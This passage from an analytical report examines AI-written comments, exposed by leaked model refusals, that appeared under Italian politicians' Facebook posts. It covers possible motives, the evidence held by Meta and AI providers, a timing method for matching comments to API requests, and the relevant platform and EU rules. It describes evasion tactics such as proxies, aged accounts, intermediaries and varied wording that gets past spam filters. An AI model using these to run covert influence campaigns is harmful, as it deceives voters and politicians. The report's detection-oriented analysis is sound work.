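The refusal more likely refers to a separate proposal to amend Regulation 1308/2013, the main EU law on the common market organisation (CMO). Radio Radicale's *Commissione Agricoltura della Camera dei deputati* (2025) records a hearing on it in the Italian parliament on 12 November 2025, a year before the comments. The CMO was under discussion again in early September 2026, when a Green politician called it and the CAP fundamental to the future of European farming, according to Zazoom's *Agricoltura Guarda Verdi* (2026). The timing fits, but the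 refusal mentions only "the CMO proposal", so the link is inferred.

The proposal covers many subjects. The last column of the table is a guess at who might want to change each part, based only on its subject.

| Part of the proposal | What it concerns | Who might want to change it |
|---|---|---|
| School scheme | The supply of fruit, vegetables and milk to schools | Fruit growers, dairies, health groups |
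| Sectoral interventions | Support for particular branches of farming | Producers in those branches |
| Protein sector | A new sector in the market rules for protein crops | Crop growers, livestock farmers who buy feed, environmental groups |
| Hemp | Requirements for the crop | Hemp growers and processors |
| Marketing standards | Possible standards for cheese, protein crops and meat | Food producers, consumer groups, animal welfare groups |
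| Import duties | Additional duties on imports | Farmers, importers |
| Security of supply | Rules for emergencies and severe crises | Governments, farmers, food companies |

The proposal would also change the rules on securities, the deposits that businesses lodge as a guarantee that they will meet their obligations.

At the 2025 hearing, members of parliament heard from the farmers' organisations Coldiretti, Confagricoltura, CIA and Copagri, from an alliance of cooperatives, and from ASSICA, which represents the meat industry. Speaking at a hearing is the ordinary, open way to influence farm policy, and nothing links any of them to the comments.

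Environmental and animal-rights groups might well want amendments on meat or protein crops, but so might the businesses they criticise. The groups have less obvious reasons to care about import duties or deposits. Without knowing which amendments the operator wanted, one can't use the proposal to support Fidanza's suspicion.

The pledge is a more promising lead because an organisation that wants MEPs to sign one has to send it to them or publish it, usually under its own name. The six MEPs' offices could search their mail for requests to sign a pledge on the CMO proposal, then compare the wording and dates with the comments. A close match would considerably narrow down who might have run the campaign.

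It still wouldn't prove that the organisation ordered the comments. An overenthusiastic supporter could have automated them without telling anyone, or a contractor could have promised to "raise awareness" without explaining how. An opponent could also have copied the pledge to discredit the organisation. Messages between the organisation and the operator, or records of payments, would be much stronger evidence.

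### Lobbying, an attack or several clients

Lobbying is the best-supported motive for the CMO comments. An operator trying to change a committee's position would need votes from several parties, and so would have reason to contact both Fratelli d'Italia and the Partito Democratico.

A farm lobbying campaign could also have had a reason to contact Salvini, although he is not an MEP and farming is not his department. National ministers have to agree to changes in EU farm-market law, and he is deputy prime minister in one of the governments involved. He also leads the party on whose list Raffaele Stancanelli stood in 2024. An operator listing Italians with influence over farm policy might well have included him.

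This doesn't explain why anybody would have asked for an insult. But a lobbying campaign can include an attack, for instance by politely asking MEPs for support while insulting a party that opposes it. In that case, the Lega would be right that somebody was attacking a party, and Fidanza would be right that the purpose was lobbying.

There may also have been two unrelated campaigns, one about farm markets and one against a party. In that case, tracing the CMO comments to a lobbying group, for example, wouldn't show who had tried to insult a party on Salvini's page. The weakness of this explanation is that both campaigns would have had to start posting refusals in the same week.

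A contractor with several clients, like the paid service that Anthropic found in 2025, would explain that coincidence. If one contractor worked for both a farm-policy client and somebody who wanted to attack a party, a single badly chosen model or faulty script could have exposed both jobs at once. The clients might not know of each other. Borghi and Fidanza were both guessing at the clients, so each could be right about one client without knowing who ran the accounts.

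Comparing the profiles could help to show whether one operator or two ran them. If many of the same profiles posted the CMO refusal under Nardella's posts and the refusal to insult a party under Salvini's, a single operator would be the most likely explanation. If the two groups of profiles didn't overlap, two operators would become more likely, though a careful contractor might give each client separate accounts. The comparison should leave out comments posted after the story broke, because people could have copied both refusals as a joke.

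### Why party, language and benefit are weak evidence

All these accusations rest on clues that fit several operators. A clue helps identify an operator only if it is much more likely to appear when that operator is responsible than when someone else is.

The use of English may be only weak evidence that the operator was foreign, rather than Italian as Salvini and Borghi believed. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of foreign operators would have left refusals in English under these posts and 50% of Italian operators would have. The English text then multiplies the odds of a foreign operator by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. Someone who initially thought an Italian operator three times as likely as a foreign one would still put the chance of an Italian at about 63%, down from 75%.

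The 50% figure is plausible. An Italian who works in Brussels might write prompts in English out of habit, and one who bought ready-made software might never have changed its English template. The operator may also have written the instructions in English but asked for comments in Italian. A model that refuses such a prompt may reply in the language of the instructions, so the successful comments would have been in Italian and only the refusals in English.

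A target's party is also weak evidence of who ran the campaign, because operators comment under politicians' posts for different reasons. An attacker targets opponents, a lobbyist targets politicians who might change their vote, including some who mostly agree already, and a company that sells fake popularity comments under its own client's posts. The refusal under Salvini's post would have looked much the same whether he was an opponent, a person worth persuading or a customer.

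The politicians who received no comments are hardly more informative. Cristina Guarda, the Green MEP who had spoken about the CMO in September, is not on Giordano's list. Environmentalists might have left her out because they already had her support, or meat producers because they had no hope of getting it. Giordano may simply not have looked at her page.

Nobody can say who would have gained from the campaign if it had worked, because the amendments are unknown. Its failure let the Lega present itself as a victim and let the party's critics hint that the right was running the bots. But if the software broke down by accident, the operator would not have planned for either result.

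The gains from the failure would be good evidence of the motive only if somebody staged the refusals, and even then several people gained something. Exposure would have been bad for whoever ordered the comments, whether an environmental group, a meat producer or a political party, so the embarrassment isn't a sign of innocence.

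## Who can find the operators and which rules apply

Italpress' *Salvini "Falsi profili?"* (2026) reported on the evening of 14 November that Salvini had called for the police to investigate, but this doesn't mean that he filed a complaint. By 6 December 2026, no police complaint, prosecutor's inquiry or statement from Meta about the comments had become public, and news coverage had largely stopped after 15 November.

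Prosecutors or Meta may still have acted without the public knowing. Prosecutors can open an inquiry without announcing it, and Meta leaves some of the fake-account networks it removes out of its public threat reports, according to its policy on such networks, *Inauthentic Behavior*. The latest report, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), mainly covers the first half of the year. It came out on 27 August, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). If Meta removed an Italian network in November, the public might not hear of it until 2027.

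Italian politicians have taken more formal action against Meta before. Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Meta restricts political content on social media'* describes a complaint to AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, about the company allegedly limiting political information on Facebook and Instagram. Marco Furfaro of the Partito Democratico and Maurizio Gasparri of Forza Italia first put questions in parliament. The activist Leonardo Cecchi then filed the complaint, which 43 members of parliament from the left and right had signed. The targets in November came from the same range of parties, so a joint complaint would have been possible, but the politicians were accusing one another. AGCOM would also have needed Meta's records to make much progress.

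### What Meta can see

Meta has the most useful records about the accounts, including when each one logged in, from what kind of device and internet address, and exactly when it commented. It also has the original English text of every comment, including deleted ones if it still keeps them.

These records could largely settle whether the accounts were fake. If a hundred profiles logged in from the same few devices, one operator probably controlled them. A hijacked profile would probably show a login from an unfamiliar device shortly before its first comment about farm markets. Supporters who had signed up to a campaign tool would keep using their own phones, but the same outside program would have permission to post for all of them. The accounts of people who copied a refusal as a joke would show none of these signs.

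Meta found the networks in its August report through their behaviour, technical traces and the connections between accounts. All of them used generative AI in some form, and Meta thinks such signals are hard to hide completely even with AI. One network, run from Israel, is the closest published parallel on Meta's platforms to what Italian newspapers suspected. Its operators connected their software to an AI company's API and used it to mass-produce comments that suited the posts. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Pages.

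Unlike the comments in the Italian case, the Israeli network's comments mostly appeared under its own posts, to make them look popular, although some of its accounts also commented in local Facebook groups. Meta judged that the network was a business working for several clients, but did not name the clients or the AI company in its published account. Meta can therefore know a good deal about how a network operates without knowing, or at least without revealing, who ordered the work.

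Some operators try to confuse the technical evidence. An Iranian network in the same report used clean devices and proxies, which are computers that relay internet traffic and hide its origin. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they had aged. If an operator bought an account like this, the creation record would lead to the seller, who may have created it years earlier and in another country.

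A careful client can also hide behind intermediaries. Meta found that foreign freelancers, probably working for Russians, were behind a network that operated from France and Spain. If investigators had stopped at the freelancers, they would have identified real people but been wrong about who was responsible. The Italian politicians who asked who was "behind" the comments wanted to know who the client was, but Meta's login data might lead only to the contractor.

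### What the AI company and outside researchers can see

If the comments came through a commercial API, the model's provider had the prompts, the answers and the customer's billing details. The prompts would show whether somebody had asked for insults, which politicians the request named and what the pledge was. The billing details could lead to a company or a person. The provider keeps such records only for a limited time, which may depend on the customer's contract, so somebody would have to ask for them fairly soon.

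It isn't clear which company to ask for records, because nobody has identified the model. Meta sells access to models through an API, so it could start by searching its own records. If an operator bought access through an intermediary, the provider's records would show the requests as the intermediary's, and investigators would also need the intermediary's logs. Some models can run on an operator's own computer, and then no provider would have a record.

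Outside researchers have neither the logins nor the prompts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives them some access to platform data, and Meta runs a research archive, the Meta Content Library. *Exploring the Zombie Internet* used the library to study coordinated networks on Facebook. The study's software continuously monitored accounts for signs of coordinated sharing, and the researchers then examined account details and the 500 most-viewed posts from each of three networks. One spread propaganda for Vladimir Putin, another promoted online gambling, and the third consisted of groups full of adult content and fraudulent links.

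That method would need changes to work on the Italian comments. They were replies to other people's posts and most probably had few views, so a sample of a network's most-viewed posts could miss them entirely. Researchers would do better to start with the seven politicians' pages and collect every comment from early November onwards. They could then compare wording, posting times and accounts, and perhaps establish that the accounts were coordinated. They still couldn't tell who was paying unless the operator had disclosed it.

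The politicians' staff could help by saving the comments before anyone deletes them. A screenshot helps, but links to the comment and the profile are much more useful because Meta can use them to find the original record.

### Matching a comment with a request

Meta knows which accounts posted the refusals, and the provider knows which customer received them, but neither company can connect the two alone. To do so, Meta could send the provider a list of the comments with their exact times, without naming any users, and the provider could search its logs for the same text shortly before each one.

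The wording of the comments is the best clue to who ran the accounts. The comments under the MEPs' posts differed slightly, and if the model wrote each one separately, each should match a different answer in the provider's logs. If one customer received all the versions, each a few seconds before an account published it, that would be very hard to explain as a coincidence.

Timing can help even if the provider no longer has the text and has kept only a record of when each request arrived. Suppose that the software posts within ten seconds of receiving an answer, and that an uninvolved customer sends one request a minute on average, at random times. The chance that this customer happens to have sent a request in the ten seconds before a given comment is

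1 − e^(−10/60) ≈ 0.15

The chance that such a customer matches all *k* comments by coincidence is about 0.15 to the power *k*. Among a million such customers, about 85 would match five comments by chance. The expected number who match ten is below 0.01, so a customer who did would deserve a close look.

These figures are invented, and the calculation is optimistic because real customers don't send requests at random times. Many are busiest during office hours, when politicians also tend to post. A large customer that sends a request every second would match nearly every comment, even if it wasn't involved. The provider can check for this by shifting all the comment times by, for example, 37 minutes and repeating the search. A customer that matches just as well the second time probably matched the first time only because it is busy.

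The method also depends on how the software worked. If it waited a random time of up to an hour before posting, even the customer with one request a minute would match every comment, and only the text would help. If the operator requested a single comment and posted it from all the accounts, there would be only one request to find, possibly from days earlier.

A good match would identify a customer's account with the AI company. Somebody could have stolen the customer's API key, or the customer could be a contractor, but the account would still give the police a name and a payment to start from. That is more than anyone in Italy had produced by the end of the coverage.

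The companies have some experience working together. Meta shares information about threats with other companies and with governments, partly because the people behind such operations tend to use several platforms and models. It also publishes technical details of the networks it removes so that others can look for them. Somebody at Meta would first have to decide that the Italian comments were worth the time.

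### Whether the comments broke Meta's rules

Meta bans *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, which broadly means accounts that work together and mislead others about who is behind them. Under its current policy, false identities must be central to the operation, and the operators must use "adversarial methods" to avoid detection or to appear authentic. Meta treats this as an especially sophisticated form of inauthentic behaviour, a wider category that it also bans.

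A network of fake Italian accounts urging MEPs to sign a pledge would meet the first condition. Varying the text to get past spam filters would probably help meet the second. The subject, farm markets, wouldn't matter because Meta applies the rule regardless of content. The rule also covers both domestic and foreign operators.

The definition no longer requires operators to "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Under that condition, the operator of a lobbying campaign could have objected that the comments were meant for six MEPs and not for the public.

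Size would be no obstacle either. In a Russian operation aimed at Hungary, Meta removed six Facebook accounts and four Pages, and the Iranian operation that Axios covered had 35 accounts. Even the lowest plausible estimate of the Italian episode, a few dozen accounts, is in that range.

Meta calls such an operation "foreign interference" if the operators are in a different country from the audience. This definition would be awkward to apply to a lobbyist in Brussels who comments under Italian MEPs' posts, because the MEPs work in the same city but their posts are mostly for readers in Italy.

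The rule fits much less well if real supporters agreed to let software post for them, as DFRLab found that Lega supporters had done in 2018. The policy is about who is speaking, and nobody here has a false identity. The supporters presumably agree with the message, although readers may misjudge how much effort they made. A comment that a model wrote and a willing person posted under their own name would therefore probably not break this rule, even if a hundred others posted something similar. Meta might still object to the tool under other rules, for instance if it controlled accounts in a way the company doesn't allow.

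Facebook has acted against real users who work together. In September 2021 it announced a policy against "coordinated social harm", for groups that spread misinformation or hate without breaking the rules on inauthentic content. It immediately used the policy to shut down much of a German network behind the Querdenken conspiracy theory, which had encouraged resistance to Covid restrictions, according to Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021). A request to support an amendment on farm markets is very different from that kind of harm. Organised insults against a party might be slightly more similar, but rude comments about parties are very common, and Meta would have to explain why these were worse.

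### What EU and Italian law could add

The DSA's duties on systemic risk apply to Meta as the platform, not to the person who runs a bot network. The European Commission would have to show that Meta had failed in these duties, for instance by doing too little about a serious and recurring risk. One batch of strange comments would be weak evidence of this, much weaker than evidence that Meta had repeatedly ignored reports about the same network. Whether a particular commenter was a bot or a willing supporter would matter only indirectly.

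Before the comments appeared, the Commission was already investigating whether Meta met its DSA duties on systemic risk and transparency, as Virkkunen (2026), the executive vice-president responsible, confirmed in a written answer on 9 March. The Commission had opened proceedings in 2024 because it suspected Meta of making political content less visible in its recommendations, and it had also sent the company requests for information. Findings from an ongoing investigation are confidential, so the Commission could in principle ask about the Italian comments without the politicians or the public hearing of it for some time.

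Those proceedings and the AGCOM complaint both concern political content that users may see too little of. The November comments raise nearly the opposite problem, but a platform that removes suspicious political comments more aggressively risks more complaints like the one to AGCOM.

The EU's rules on the transparency of political advertising might apply if somebody paid for the comments. *Meta mette al bando le pubblicità politiche nell'Unione Europea* (L'Indipendente, 2025) reported that Meta called those rules "unsustainable" and, in response, announced in July 2025 that it would stop accepting political, electoral and social-issue ads in the EU from 10 October that year. But nobody bought the Italian comments from Meta as ads, so a regulator would have to argue that a comment can be advertising when a client pays a contractor to post it, and would need proof of the payment. An unpaid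 supporter who posts an AI-written comment looks much more like a citizen expressing an opinion than an advertiser.

Meta's withdrawal may have had the unwanted effect of making hidden campaigning relatively more attractive. An organisation that wants MEPs to support an amendment can no longer pay to promote its request on Facebook under its own name, though it can still write to them or post on its own page. There is no evidence that the ban led to these comments.

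The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, could also be relevant. A case would have to establish who had used the model, whether the duty covered this kind of text, and whether it already applied in mid-November. The refusals would be weak evidence of concealment, since anyone who read one could guess that an AI had written it. Fluent comments that readers took for a person's own words would be better evidence, but nobody has identified any.

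In Italy, an impersonation case would be easiest to make for a hijacked account or a profile with photos stolen from a real person. Investigators would need to find the owner of the account or photos, and then whoever had used them. A case involving an invented name would depend more on how the law defines a false identity. A willing supporter posting under their own name impersonates nobody, even if a model wrote the comment. Any case under Italy's AI rules would be difficult in practice for the same reason as the others, because nobody knows who sent the prompts.

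### New rules or better enforcement

Salvini and the Lega mainly asked for names. In the remarks il Giornale quoted, Fidanza didn't propose a law either. There is still a reasonable case for new rules, because none of these politicians can get the names without help from companies that may see no reason to look.

When politicians report a suspected network, a rule could require the platform to tell them, or a regulator, what it has found. Another could require platforms and AI companies to preserve the relevant records as soon as they receive a credible report. This seems better than making them keep all prompts for longer, since people put a lot of private information into chatbots. A duty to label automatic posts would cover supporters who let software comment for them. They could still take part, and an MEP's assistant would know not to count their comments as letters from constituents.

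Some people would go further and require proof of identity to open an account. That would make fake profiles harder to create, but it wouldn't stop anyone from hijacking real ones or recruiting willing supporters, which are two of the likelier explanations if Fanpage was right that real users were involved. It would also discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

The main objection to new rules is that platforms don't fully enforce the ones they have. *Social Media Manipulation*, by the NATO-accredited research centre NATO StratCom COE, describes an experiment on seven platforms in which more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 fake reactions and other engagement. On average, the platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified, the highest rate in the series so far. Results differed a lot between platforms, however, and fake engagement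 was still cheap and easy to buy.

Those accounts delivered only about three pieces of engagement each, which gives a platform few chances to notice them. If the platform removes an account a month later, the customer has already received what they paid for. Removal would also come too late if an MEP's assistant had read a comment on the day it appeared.

Removal also tends not to last. Meta first reported on Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign, in 2022. Earlier this year the campaign went quiet for more than a month, then returned with the same tactics, this time targeting Hungary before its election. Meta says it blocks most of the campaign's ads before anyone sees them, but the people behind it have kept going for four years since Meta publicly named them.

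The objection is mostly right about the Italian comments. If the accounts were fake, Meta's existing rules already banned them, and Meta and probably an AI company already held the records most likely to identify the operator. A new offence would have made little difference until someone compared those records. The case for new rules is stronger if the accounts belonged to willing supporters, because Meta could then have investigated thoroughly and found no breach of its rule on fake networks.
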